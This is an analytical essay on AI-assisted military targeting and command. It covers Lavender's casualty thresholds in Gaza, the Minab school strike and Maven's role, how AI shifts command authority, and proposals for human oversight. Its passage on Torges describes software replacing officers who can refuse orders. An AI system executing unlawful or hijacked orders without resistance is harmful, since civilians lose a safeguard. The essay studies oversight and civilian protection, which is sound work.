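Other people decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. Abraham's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant in the first weeks of the war, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (Kingsley and colleagues, 2024) found that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian harm. They could sometimes risk five civilians, and rarely ten or more. The military acknowledged that its rules changed after the Hamas attack on 7 October, but said its forces followed the law.

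These findings support the argument that commanders' thresholds mattered more than the software. Suppose an army strikes 1,000 homes, each holding five civilians besides the target, and 10 per cent of the targets are not militants. The strikes kill 5,100 civilians, including the 100 men the software wrongly marked. Perfect software would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes and save 600 civilians. If the commanders instead held fire until the average home held one civilian besides the target, they would save 4,000.

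But the limit applies to each strike, so its effect also depends on how many targets the software supplies. At 50 targets a year, a limit of 20 allows at most 1,000 civilian deaths. With 37,000 names it allows 740,000, about a third of Gaza's population. Far fewer people died, but a limit per strike does little to restrict the total when a machine supplies so many targets. Only a limit on the total doesn't loosen automatically as the software gets faster. The Times reported that an order of 8 October also set a limit of this kind, 500 civilians at risk a day, and that the military removed it two days later.

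The limit also depended on a guess about how many people were at home. Abraham's sources described a program that multiplied the number of people who lived in a house before the war by the share of the neighbourhood that had not fled. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house where ten people had lived counted as five. This is reasonable for a randomly chosen house, but another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, so they were choosing houses that were probably occupied. If families had left or stayed together, the man's house was likely to hold all ten people. The army's method for finding militants therefore made its estimates of civilian harm too low, and an officer who looked at only one of the two programs could not have noticed the error.

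### An hour into the war

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites the provincial governor for the time of the strike, 10.45 in the morning, which was an hour after the American and Israeli attack on Iran began.

A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026). Minab's prosecutor gave 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) reports at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and a July letter from senators mentions reports of at least 175 (U.S. Senate, 2026).

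The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that satellite images show a wall went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. American databases still listed the school as part of the base ten years later.

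In September 2026, Bloomberg published the fullest account of how the Minab school strike happened, relying on officials who described an internal Pentagon review. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) notes that the review itself remains unpublished. The most detailed summary is *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), though its headline goes further than the officials, who described three failures that compounded each other: outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure.

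### Who could have noticed the school?

A 2018 satellite image already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry. The main target database dates from the 1980s and still needs a lot of manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

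The New York Times reported that the military's imagery of the site was seven years old. If so, it was taken at about the time the analyst noticed the school, and after the playground markings had appeared. Newer pictures would have helped, but anyone who didn't already believe the building was a barracks would probably have recognized a school even in the old ones. Reuters (2026) reported that the school also had its own website.

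Senior commanders had another chance to check the intelligence shortly before the war. Three sources told CNN that the commanders were warned that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (relayed in Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts appeared in the software that staff use to develop targets. CNN reporter Cohen writes that the commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The commanders had a prediction, a reason to doubt it and a way to check it, and they made a judgment in the strict sense when they decided that checking wasn't worth the delay.

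Target vetting, a separate and optional step, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Central Command used it.

Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent. These teams used to help commanders confirm that targets were military and compile no-strike lists that included schools, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. The Intercept (2026) reports that the department's specialist centre went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and officials told Bloomberg that Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site.

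A full team might not have found the school either. At one hour per target, ten people would need two and a half weeks to check 1,000 targets, and one person would need about six months. So the full team would have had to pick the riskiest targets, and a site listed as a naval base might not have stood out. Current and former members of the programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether more staff would have prevented the deaths, but that the programme could have made a difference.

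### What Maven recommended and what people approved

*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, Maven recommended attacking the Minab site on the first day. Building and vetting a list of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much, and some reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do.

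If that is accurate, the staff made an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure. They took the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was sound, although the software may not have been designed to give one. Officers need to know which checks a tool performs before they can judge how far to rely on it.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon insists that Maven does not select targets, but The Decoder cites earlier press reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Suggesting targets is very different in law from selecting them, but the difference is much smaller if staff accept nearly every suggestion, and nobody has published the acceptance rate.

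Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. On 16 September, witnesses told a congressional hearing in Washington that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the witnesses' concern that software may find targets faster than people can verify them.

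That concern applies better to a vehicle that may drive away in ten minutes than to the school in Minab, which could not move and which the United States had about nine years to notice. The time pressure came from an order in late February for a very large first wave, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), by July Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Surprise justifies striking some targets on the first day, but a force that would run short of targets within five months could have left the ones with old records until somebody had checked them.

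### What the United States has acknowledged

The military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck, according to an official cited by Associated Press (2026). The first two stages of its standard damage assessment, finished within a week, pointed to an American strike. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't sure, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

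In May, Cooper told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made". In July, Trump said old intelligence might have been the cause, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. None of these statements is a formal admission.

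On 17 September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that American forces hit the school in an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, ruling out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. It found no evidence of military use, and judged that the United States had acted recklessly because it knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Washington did not answer the mission's request for information, so the mission too worked without the American targeting file.

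The UN mission and Bloomberg's sources also differ about why the building became a target. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, relays the mission's finding that the United States relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander there. Bloomberg's officials said the databases listed the site as an IRGC facility. Both may be true, since the intelligence would seem more plausible if the site was listed that way. But if the intelligence was the main reason for the strike, Maven's recommendation mattered less than Bloomberg's account suggests.

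An investigating general from outside Central Command submitted a first report in April. According to Cohen, the command then held on to it, and by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. One official said the separate investigation replaced that stage. Other sources said both could have run at the same time, and that officers still attacking Iran needed the lessons. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections. The findings were still unreleased on 26 November.

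Central Command has been quicker to reach conclusions that clear it. Asked about 38 other damaged schools and medical sites, Cooper said a "comprehensive assessment" had linked none of them to American munitions, according to Airwars. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

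### More AI to check the intelligence

Central Command has since tightened its procedures, according to Bloomberg. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Staff now use more publicly available information about civilian activity and must review and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike.

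Using AI this way makes sense because comparing a thousand old entries with recent images, maps and school websites is tedious work with plenty of data and a clear aim, which is where Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best. This use also has the software look for reasons to stop, which the economists' model suggests is the more valuable skill once prediction is good. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that do this, so they don't get them.

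The public information is probably the most useful change, because checking an old military record requires evidence from outside its database. Software that only rereads the record will detect no inconsistency. Maven also can't correct the official databases. If it flags a clinic that the database lists as a depot, and an analyst removes the clinic from today's list without fixing the entry, the next staff to plan a strike will start with the same mistake. This happened with the analyst's note in 2019.

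The new checks could also make people less careful, since staff reportedly relied on Maven for warnings it could not yet give. Central Command could test for this by adding files for known schools and hospitals, under their old military labels, to a training queue.

### A software failure or an organisational one?

One possible explanation is that the software failed because Maven recommended a school as a target, gave no warning and encouraged misplaced trust. Palantir's later changes give this some support, since they show that software could perform the missing check. But they don't show that the lack of a check caused the strike, and a company should be able to improve a product after a disaster without this being treated as an admission of fault.

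The other explanation is that the organisation made the mistake and the software passed it on faster. The wrong label had been in the database for years before Maven used it. Analysts, commanders and the people who cut the civilian-harm teams all made choices that would have endangered the school even if the system had been entirely manual. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

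The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 shows that this kind of mistake can happen without AI. The embassy had moved three years earlier, but the targeting and no-strike databases still had its old address. CIA officers picked the building because they thought it was a Yugoslav arms agency, and the strike killed three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the target beforehand, but the attack still went ahead.

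Belgrade doesn't rule out the possibility that software made a difference in Minab. The expected number of mistaken strikes is the number of targets, multiplied by the share whose records fail to show a civilian site, multiplied by the chance that a review misses the error. Suppose one record in 200 has such an error. A staff that prepares 100 targets and catches 90 per cent of the errors should expect 0.05 mistaken strikes. A staff that uses software to prepare 1,000 targets and catches only half the errors should expect 2.5. The database is equally bad in both cases, but the second staff should expect fifty times as many mistaken strikes, because it prepares ten times as many targets and is five times as likely to miss each error.

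Some of the evidence that could separate the two explanations probably exists already.

| Evidence | Suggests a software failure | Suggests an organisational failure |
|---|---|---|
| Target lists drawn up before Maven | The school is not on them | The school is already on them |
| Maven's log for the site | A model classified the building or raised its priority | Maven copied the old entry unchanged |
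| Warnings about old intelligence | They existed elsewhere, but Maven did not display them | Commanders saw them and went ahead |
| Time spent on each file | Staff checked targets less when Maven recommended them | Staff rushed every file equally |

The public evidence suggests that the mistake began with an organisational failure. Several independent news reports describe the stale record, the unlinked note and the staff cuts, while only Bloomberg's sources describe Maven's recommendation. CNN's account of the warnings also supports this explanation, although it seems to conflict with the claim that staff were waiting for Maven to warn them. The accounts could both be true if the warnings appeared in one program and the recommendations in another, or if senior commanders saw alerts that their staff never did. It is still unknown how much the software added to the danger by lengthening the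 list and shortening the review.

The case of one school can't show whether the software weakened the review of targets, but the other targets from the first day might. Investigators could check all the targets of 28 February against current images and count how many records were wrong. They could then compare targets that Maven recommended with targets that staff proposed, matched by the age of the record. If wrong records passed review equally often in both groups, and staff spent as long on each target, the software probably did little to weaken the review. If wrong records passed more often when Maven had recommended the target, fixing the database would remove only part of the danger.

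## Does AI move command authority up or down, and what must leaders do?

Before the strike on the school in Minab, senior commanders set the pace of the first day's attacks, while an analyst's 2019 note about the building never reached the target database. The analyst who knew about the building had no authority, and the commanders did not know what the note said. AI could narrow or widen this gap between knowledge and authority, depending on who makes which decisions.

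### One rule at the top or many judgments below

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to move some authority up the chain of command and some down. When people can specify a judgment in advance, senior commanders have a reason to keep the decision, as the corps commander in the farm example did with the limit of two civilian deaths. Other judgment moves down to captains, sergeants and analysts, because a commander can't assess every prediction personally.

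Which arrangement works better depends on how often something unexpected happens. Suppose a rule from headquarters gives the right decision in 98 per cent of the cases headquarters foresaw, but in only 50 per cent of those it did not. Junior officers deciding for themselves are right 90 per cent of the time in both kinds of case. The rule does better than the officers as long as fewer than one case in six is unforeseen. If the enemy starts moving launchers in ambulances and a third of cases become unforeseen, the rule's accuracy falls to 82 per cent. Headquarters may be slow to notice, because its reports will still show everyone following the rule.

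Software could apply the rule to the foreseen cases and send the unforeseen ones to a person, but it often won't recognise such cases, because a combine harvester under a net can look like an ordinary launcher. With one case in six unforeseen, this approach would give the right decision about 97 per cent of the time if the software recognised every unforeseen case.

When AI moves decisions down to junior people, it also tends to increase their workload more than their authority. An analyst who has to clear forty alerts a shift makes many decisions, but other people chose the alert threshold, the map and the two buttons on the screen.

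### From strategic corporal to political corporal

In his 1999 article "The Strategic Corporal", General Charles Krulak, then head of the US Marine Corps, described a squad leader trying to keep armed factions apart in an invented African country, with a television crew nearby. A corporal is one of the lowest ranks with any command, but in that situation one corporal's mistake could damage the whole mission. Krulak concluded that the armed forces needed better character and leadership at the lowest levels of command. Goldfarb and Lindsay think the scandals over prisoner abuse and targeting errors in Iraq and Afghanistan supported his conclusion.

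Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make the corporal more important by extending the corporal's reach. A squad leader who can call up drones and target recommendations can affect events many kilometres away. That person has to read a prediction, judge whether the data behind it are good, and decide whether acting on it would help the mission. They also want the corporal to be "a talented hacker" who can reprogram the system when a problem arises that nobody planned for.

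Repairing software is a lot to ask of a 22-year-old corporal. At the 18th Airborne Corps, company engineers did this work. Language models that write code make the "hacker corporal" more plausible than in 2020, but a corporal who changes a filter overnight has nobody to test the change before morning. It may be more realistic to train junior troops to notice when a tool has stopped working and to give them the authority to switch it off.

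Some of the new decisions made by junior personnel are openly political. One of Abraham's sources said that employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry were counted as militants in Lavender's training data. Whoever made that choice took a position on whether working for a hostile government makes someone a fighter. States argue about that question in treaties, but here a junior officer or an engineer may have decided it. Goldfarb and Lindsay call the person in this position a "political corporal".

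At the same time, they expect political leaders to become more involved in tactics. Politicians have been able to intervene in individual targeting decisions for decades, and now they are writing rules for the software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* describes a Senate committee's plan for a review process covering human judgment, testing, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. Two specialists, Jack Shanahan and Paul Scharre, agreed at a June conference that laws as well as Pentagon policy must govern military AI. Scharre wanted the law to be loose enough for the Pentagon to keep up with the technology.

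Political scientists often describe good relations between civilian leaders and generals as an "unequal dialogue", in which both argue frankly and the civilians decide. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to extend this dialogue into technical matters. Civilians will have to understand the military effects of the values they put into a system, and officers will have to discuss political goals to know which values to use. If a minister has views on civilian casualties but finds alert thresholds too technical to discuss, a contractor will in practice set part of the policy on casualties.

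More participants also means more people who can block a decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay worry that this could lead to paralysis, or to bargaining in which each office protects its own interests.

### Fewer people who can refuse an order

Stefan Torges has the opposite worry in *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought. An order such as "Take and hold this island" becomes thousands of smaller orders as officers at each level split up the task. These officers mostly obey, but they can query an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. If obedient software replaces them, a bad order from the top meets no resistance, whether it comes from a hacker, a general planning a coup or a faulty AI system.

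Suppose an order passes through five officers, each of whom would refuse 20 per cent of unlawful orders and, by mistake, 2 per cent of lawful ones. If they decide independently and one refusal is enough to stop an order, they stop 67 per cent of unlawful orders and about 10 per cent of lawful ones. If software that never refuses replaces four of them, the remaining officer stops 20 per cent of unlawful orders and 2 per cent of lawful ones. A commander who intends to give only lawful orders would see the change as a clear improvement.

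This helps explain Torges's prediction about the safeguards he adapts from the control of nuclear weapons. He expects commanders to welcome codes that prove an order is genuine and limits on how much of the force one hacked system can reach, because both protect their control. They have less reason to want a requirement for a second person's approval or subordinates who can refuse, because these restrict the commander.

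Torges's argument assumes that the software is perfectly loyal. Current language models refuse some requests, so developers could train models to refuse unlawful orders. But the company that trains the model would then decide much of what it refuses, and the Pentagon objected to something similar in its dispute with Anthropic.

The Pentagon's plans for AI agents affect the same middle ranks. An agent is software that works through a series of steps towards a goal without asking a person at each one. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* puts the department's chief digital and AI office in charge of a project to develop agents with several regional commands. The project covers campaign planning through to execution, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law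 firm's guide for contractors. A single leader runs the project and is accountable for it, with monthly reports to the deputy secretary, but this doesn't make clear who is accountable for a plan that an agent produces.

If a commander tells an AI agent to reopen a supply road by Thursday, it might divide the job into tasks, assign drones and lorries, and replan when it finds a bridge down, which is work that captains and majors do today. On paper the commander is still using mission command, but the captains and majors lose the choice of method to the agent and to the people who configured it months earlier. Some authority therefore moves to an earlier point in time and to people outside the chain of command, rather than simply up or down.

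### Do headquarters grow or shrink?

If AI requires more judgment from more people, headquarters should grow. Goldfarb and Lindsay say this has already happened, with staffs becoming larger and better educated as surveillance data multiplied, though they give no figures. The Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that authorised posts at the American regional commands it examined had risen by about half since 2001. Much of the increase came from creating commands for North America and Africa, which had little to do with data. The best evidence that headquarters can shrink is the 18th Airborne Corps's small targeting cell, though there are doubts about whom that comparison counted. A fair test would count everyone who works on a given number of targets, including contractors and the people who label images, before and after a headquarters adopts the software.

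The American plan for an autonomy command shows how new technology can lead to new headquarters. In April 2026, U.S. Southern Command announced one for its own region (*Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). That spring, according to DefenseScoop, Hegseth also promised a subordinate command for the whole military. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) reports that by 30 September this had become a full combatant command with "service-like authorities" under a four-star officer, the highest rank in peacetime.

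The Army then ordered its own autonomy command in a memo dated 1 October, according to Scanlon (2026) in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. The other services will each have a component command too, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. In the speech announcing the new command, Hegseth also promised to cut the number of generals and admirals by 20 per cent, so the United States may end up with fewer of them to run more headquarters.

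Weeks (2026) points out in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that the new command still needs approval from Congress. The Senate committee's bill would allow, but not require, the Pentagon to create it. The committee chose this after what an official called a "very long, very spirited" debate, influenced partly by the drone forces that Ukraine and Russia set up in 2024 and 2025.

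US plans for autonomous warfare move some authority up and some down. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gives one manager power to direct how the services buy uncrewed systems and to enforce common technical standards. But the team building a new autonomous warfare command wants frontline units to test equipment and further funding to depend on their results. In a letter quoted in IANS's *US plans new command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the team writes that "the ideal Pacific portfolio is not right for Europe". It aims to have the command running by 1 October 2027.

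This division is sensible because common standards let a European unit use a drone designed for the Pacific. But a standard can also settle questions that would otherwise be left to a unit's judgment. For example, if the common message format has fields for a target's type and position but none for the software's confidence, no unit can set its own confidence threshold, even if it is free to choose its drones.

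### Three proposals for commanding software

A brigade must hold a river until Friday. Its commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and desired result, is to stop the enemy from crossing and, if possible, to keep the bridge usable. Software directs the brigade's drones and recommends artillery strikes. On Wednesday several hundred refugees crowd onto the bridge, with enemy vehicles among them. The commander foresaw an attack on the bridge but not the presence of refugees.

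Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose in *Meaningful Human Command* that commanders treat software somewhat as they would treat a subordinate under mission command, where the commander sets the intent, roles, rules and limits, and then monitors progress. They reject the more familiar term "meaningful human control" because it assumes that machines have little autonomy and people supervise them closely. The Australian philosopher Kate Devitt had earlier used the name "meaningful human command" for a proposal based on written directives, modelled on the documents in which patients state in advance which treatments they would accept. Before the battle, the brigade commander would specify where the software may act, against what and until when, and the software would have to stay within those limits.

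For the bridge, a good directive would tell the software to stop and ask a person if it detects civilians near a target. This works only if the software can recognise refugees through smoke and somebody is free to answer. A narrow directive will produce constant requests for help, but broadening it allows the software to act in situations that nobody imagined.

Human subordinates deal with such gaps by using their understanding of the commander's purpose. Hepworth and colleagues list the principles of mission command, such as mutual trust and disciplined initiative. For several of these principles, they answer "Yes and No" to whether a machine can meet them, depending on context. Trust, for example, is supposed to be mutual, and a captain who distrusts an order may call the commander, but software will do so only if someone has built it to.

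Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, think that asking for approval at the end is too late, because the software has already positioned forces and ranked targets. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they propose translating the commander's intent into limits and weights that guide every step. Designers and commanders would set these before the operation and adjust them as conditions change. For example, they might set the brigade's software to accept up to six hours of delay to keep the bridge.

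Their mathematical sketch divides a machine's behaviour into slow-changing parts, which include the commander's intent and policy limits, and fast-changing parts, which are reactions to local events. A weighting strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission, the acceptable risk and the situation. They call the machine's resulting behaviour S, but the caption to their diagram uses S for the supervisors' constraints. The inconsistency matters because the model is supposed to close the gap between what people order and what the machine does.

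The bridge example shows a more practical problem. Refugees appearing within ten minutes are a fast, local change, and a weighting that favours the slow parts could suppress the reaction the commander would most want. Encoding the intent also requires somebody to put an exact number on "if possible". This is useful if the commander and the designer discuss it, but dangerous if the designer guesses, because the commander never sees the number.

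Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, give people a larger role. They want mandatory human checkpoints when an operation crosses set levels of escalation, and logs that investigators can audit. They would involve people more when the risk is high and allow more autonomy when time is short. These two rules conflict in the case of the crowded bridge, which is both high-risk and urgent. Someone has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority, and for a target full of civilians it should be the one that involves people more.

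Pfaff asks when a commander should trust what the software concludes. A staff can check whether software has labelled a tank correctly and build up a record of its reliability. They can't check a plan this way, because nobody knows the result beforehand. Even afterwards, the result proves little about whether the plan was good, because it also depends on luck, such as whether the enemy runs out of fuel. Officers can rely on their experience instead, but they may then trust the plans that match their biases.

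Pfaff therefore proposes three measures of how well the whole arrangement of people, data and machines fits its surroundings. Representational fit is whether the arrangement makes the battlefield easier to understand. A display that shows the crowd on the bridge as forty "unknown objects" fits badly. Inferential fit is whether it helps the staff form and test explanations, for instance that the enemy is using the refugees as cover or that enemy vehicles are stuck among them. Adaptive fit is whether feedback improves later decisions. Designers and staffs would have to assess all three in exercises and continue during operations.

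Adaptive fit is the best of the three accounts of what trust should rest on, but it gives a commander at the bridge no rule for approving or rejecting a particular strike. Pfaff's own objection to judging plans by their results also applies to it. If success doesn't show that a plan was good, it is hard to tell whether feedback is improving the plans. Evaluators could instead score the reasoning behind each plan, as long as they did so before learning the outcome.

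| Proposal | Who does what, and when | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human command | The commander sets purpose and binding limits before the operation, then monitors | The limits don't cover the event, or the software doesn't recognise it |
| Encoded intent | Designers and commanders turn intent into weights beforehand and adjust them during the operation | A vague intent becomes a wrong number that nobody sees |
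| Fit to surroundings | Designers and staff test how the whole arrangement understands and learns, before and during operations | Feedback is slow or misleading, and the test doesn't settle a particular case |

A headquarters could use Pfaff's tests to decide whether to deploy a system, binding limits to constrain it, and weights to guide its choices within those limits. The limits deserve the most attention because a lawyer or a sergeant can read "do not fire within 300 metres of civilians" and object to it, while very few people can predict from a table of weights what the software will do in a given situation.

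All three proposals still depend on someone noticing that the situation has changed. The brigade's commander could make this easier by writing down beforehand what would make the plan wrong, such as civilians moving towards the river, and assigning a person to watch for it.

### What commanders now have to do

Commanders have always set rules of engagement, but with this software they also have to take responsibility for its thresholds. The 0.80 threshold in the farm example lasted eight months because nobody had a reason to look at it again. A simple remedy is to make every threshold expire after two weeks unless an officer named in the system renews it. A system with thirty thresholds would need about two renewals a day. Each renewal might prompt the officer to notice changed conditions, such as the start of the harvest in August.

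Leaders also have to audit the data behind the recommendations. Suppose a staff draws 100 records at random from a list of 1,000 targets, checks them against new images and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be nearly 3 per cent, which would leave almost 30 wrong targets on the list. Because a clean sample of that size is weak reassurance before a large attack, the staff should also search for the records most likely to be wrong, such as old ones and those near new roads or walls. If the random sample includes even one school wrongly listed as a target, the commander has a good reason to check the whole list.

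Leaders need to protect dissent more when fewer people are left to express it. The audit logs that Annett and Giordano recommend could help investigators, but they could also discourage officers from objecting. If the log flags everyone who overrules the software but nobody who approves a strike after four seconds, approving is safer for an officer's career. The log should record both approvals and overrides, and how long each person spent reviewing the strike. Commanders should also let a drone operator stop a strike before explaining why, and accept that some of these stops will be mistakes.

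Deciding when to slow down is harder because the software makes speed so easy. Commanders can ask what the force would lose by waiting an hour. Waiting usually loses very little when the target is a fixed site, so a commander could prohibit strikes on fixed sites by default until someone has checked a recent image, and require a signature for each exception. Even on the first day of a war, when there would be many exceptions, someone would have to request each one.

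Giving more people access to AI will not achieve any of this. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) describes a Pentagon poster, styled after the Uncle Sam recruiting campaign, that urges staff to use AI. But a major who uses a chatbot to tidy a briefing learns little about setting limits for an agent that assigns drones. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) reports that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort is a doubtful goal, though, because officers also need to recognize when they should not trust an agent.

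### Will command intuition erode?

The Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that AI will erode this ability. Officers develop it by making difficult decisions themselves, and they will get less practice if they get used to deferring to software. If every headquarters uses similar models, they may all miss the same surprise.

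Part of their evidence is weak. They cite research in which people accepted 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these were demonstrably wrong. The experiments on West Point cadets and Israeli personnel found far less deference. But those experiments lasted minutes or hours, and a habit of deferring could take years to form.

Other professions offer better evidence of lost skill. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised, but they had more trouble tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found a similar effect among Polish endoscopists. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which doctors found precancerous growths fell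 from 28 per cent before their clinics introduced AI to 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed too, but the drop was large and came within months.

The pilots' results are more worrying for armies, because command is more like knowing where you are and noticing that an instrument is wrong than it is like steering. But commanders' intuition may have been less reliable than Clausewitz's admirers suppose. People develop good intuition when they make many similar decisions and soon learn whether they were right. A general may fight one or two wars in a career, and often never learns what a different decision would have achieved.

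Software could give officers more practice than they get now. A captain might fight 200 simulated battles in a winter against an opponent that adapts, with a review after each one. Some of what the captain learned would apply only to the simulator, but traditional exercises have the same fault and happen far less often.

The skill most at risk is probably the ability to build and criticise a plan without help. Captains and majors acquire it through routine staff work, which AI agents are likely to take over first. Any loss would appear slowly, because the colonels who now review AI-generated plans learned to plan without AI. Current results may therefore overstate how well the arrangement will work around 2040, when today's captains are in charge. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) expects war to move faster than human thought and considers commander's intent and military education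 decisive in such a war. If so, officers will need to state a purpose precisely, and they can prepare for this by writing many plans, including ones that fail because their purpose is unclear.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to require written accounts of why a commander decided as they did, assign people to challenge the reasoning, keep records of bias, and maintain a way of working when the computers fail. But a busy officer will ask a language model to write the accounts. An examiner could instead question the officer in person, without a screen, and change one fact to see whether the officer's decision changes sensibly.

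Regular practice by hand would also take little time. Suppose a captain reviews 200 machine-written plans a year and, for 20 of them, drafts a plan before seeing the software's version. At the 19 minutes that people took in DASH 3, this would take a little over six hours a year. The army could compare the two versions each time to see whether the captain was losing skill and which kinds of problem the software handled badly. The captain should not choose the 20, because most people would pick the easy ones.

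## Who is accountable when many people and systems shape a decision?

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. No AI was involved. The crew were looking for a building that the Taliban had seized, but their targeting system pointed them to an empty field, so they chose a large building nearby that matched a spoken description. About a minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to a headquarters that had the hospital on its no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match.

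Moral blame for a disaster depends on whether a person acted badly, given what they knew and could do. Criminal liability depends on whether a court could convict that person of a defined offence. A state is legally responsible if it broke its obligations under international law, whether or not anyone committed a crime. An armed force that kills people by mistake can also owe their families an explanation, compensation and a fix for whatever caused the mistake, even if nobody did anything wrong.

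The United States accepted some forms of accountability for its attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, but not others. The US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none, on the grounds that they had not meant to attack a hospital. President Obama apologised, and the military paid families about $6,000 for each death as condolence, without accepting legal liability. Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity that ran the hospital, asked for an independent international inquiry, which needed the consent of the American and Afghan governments and never got it.

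### Many hands, and perhaps none

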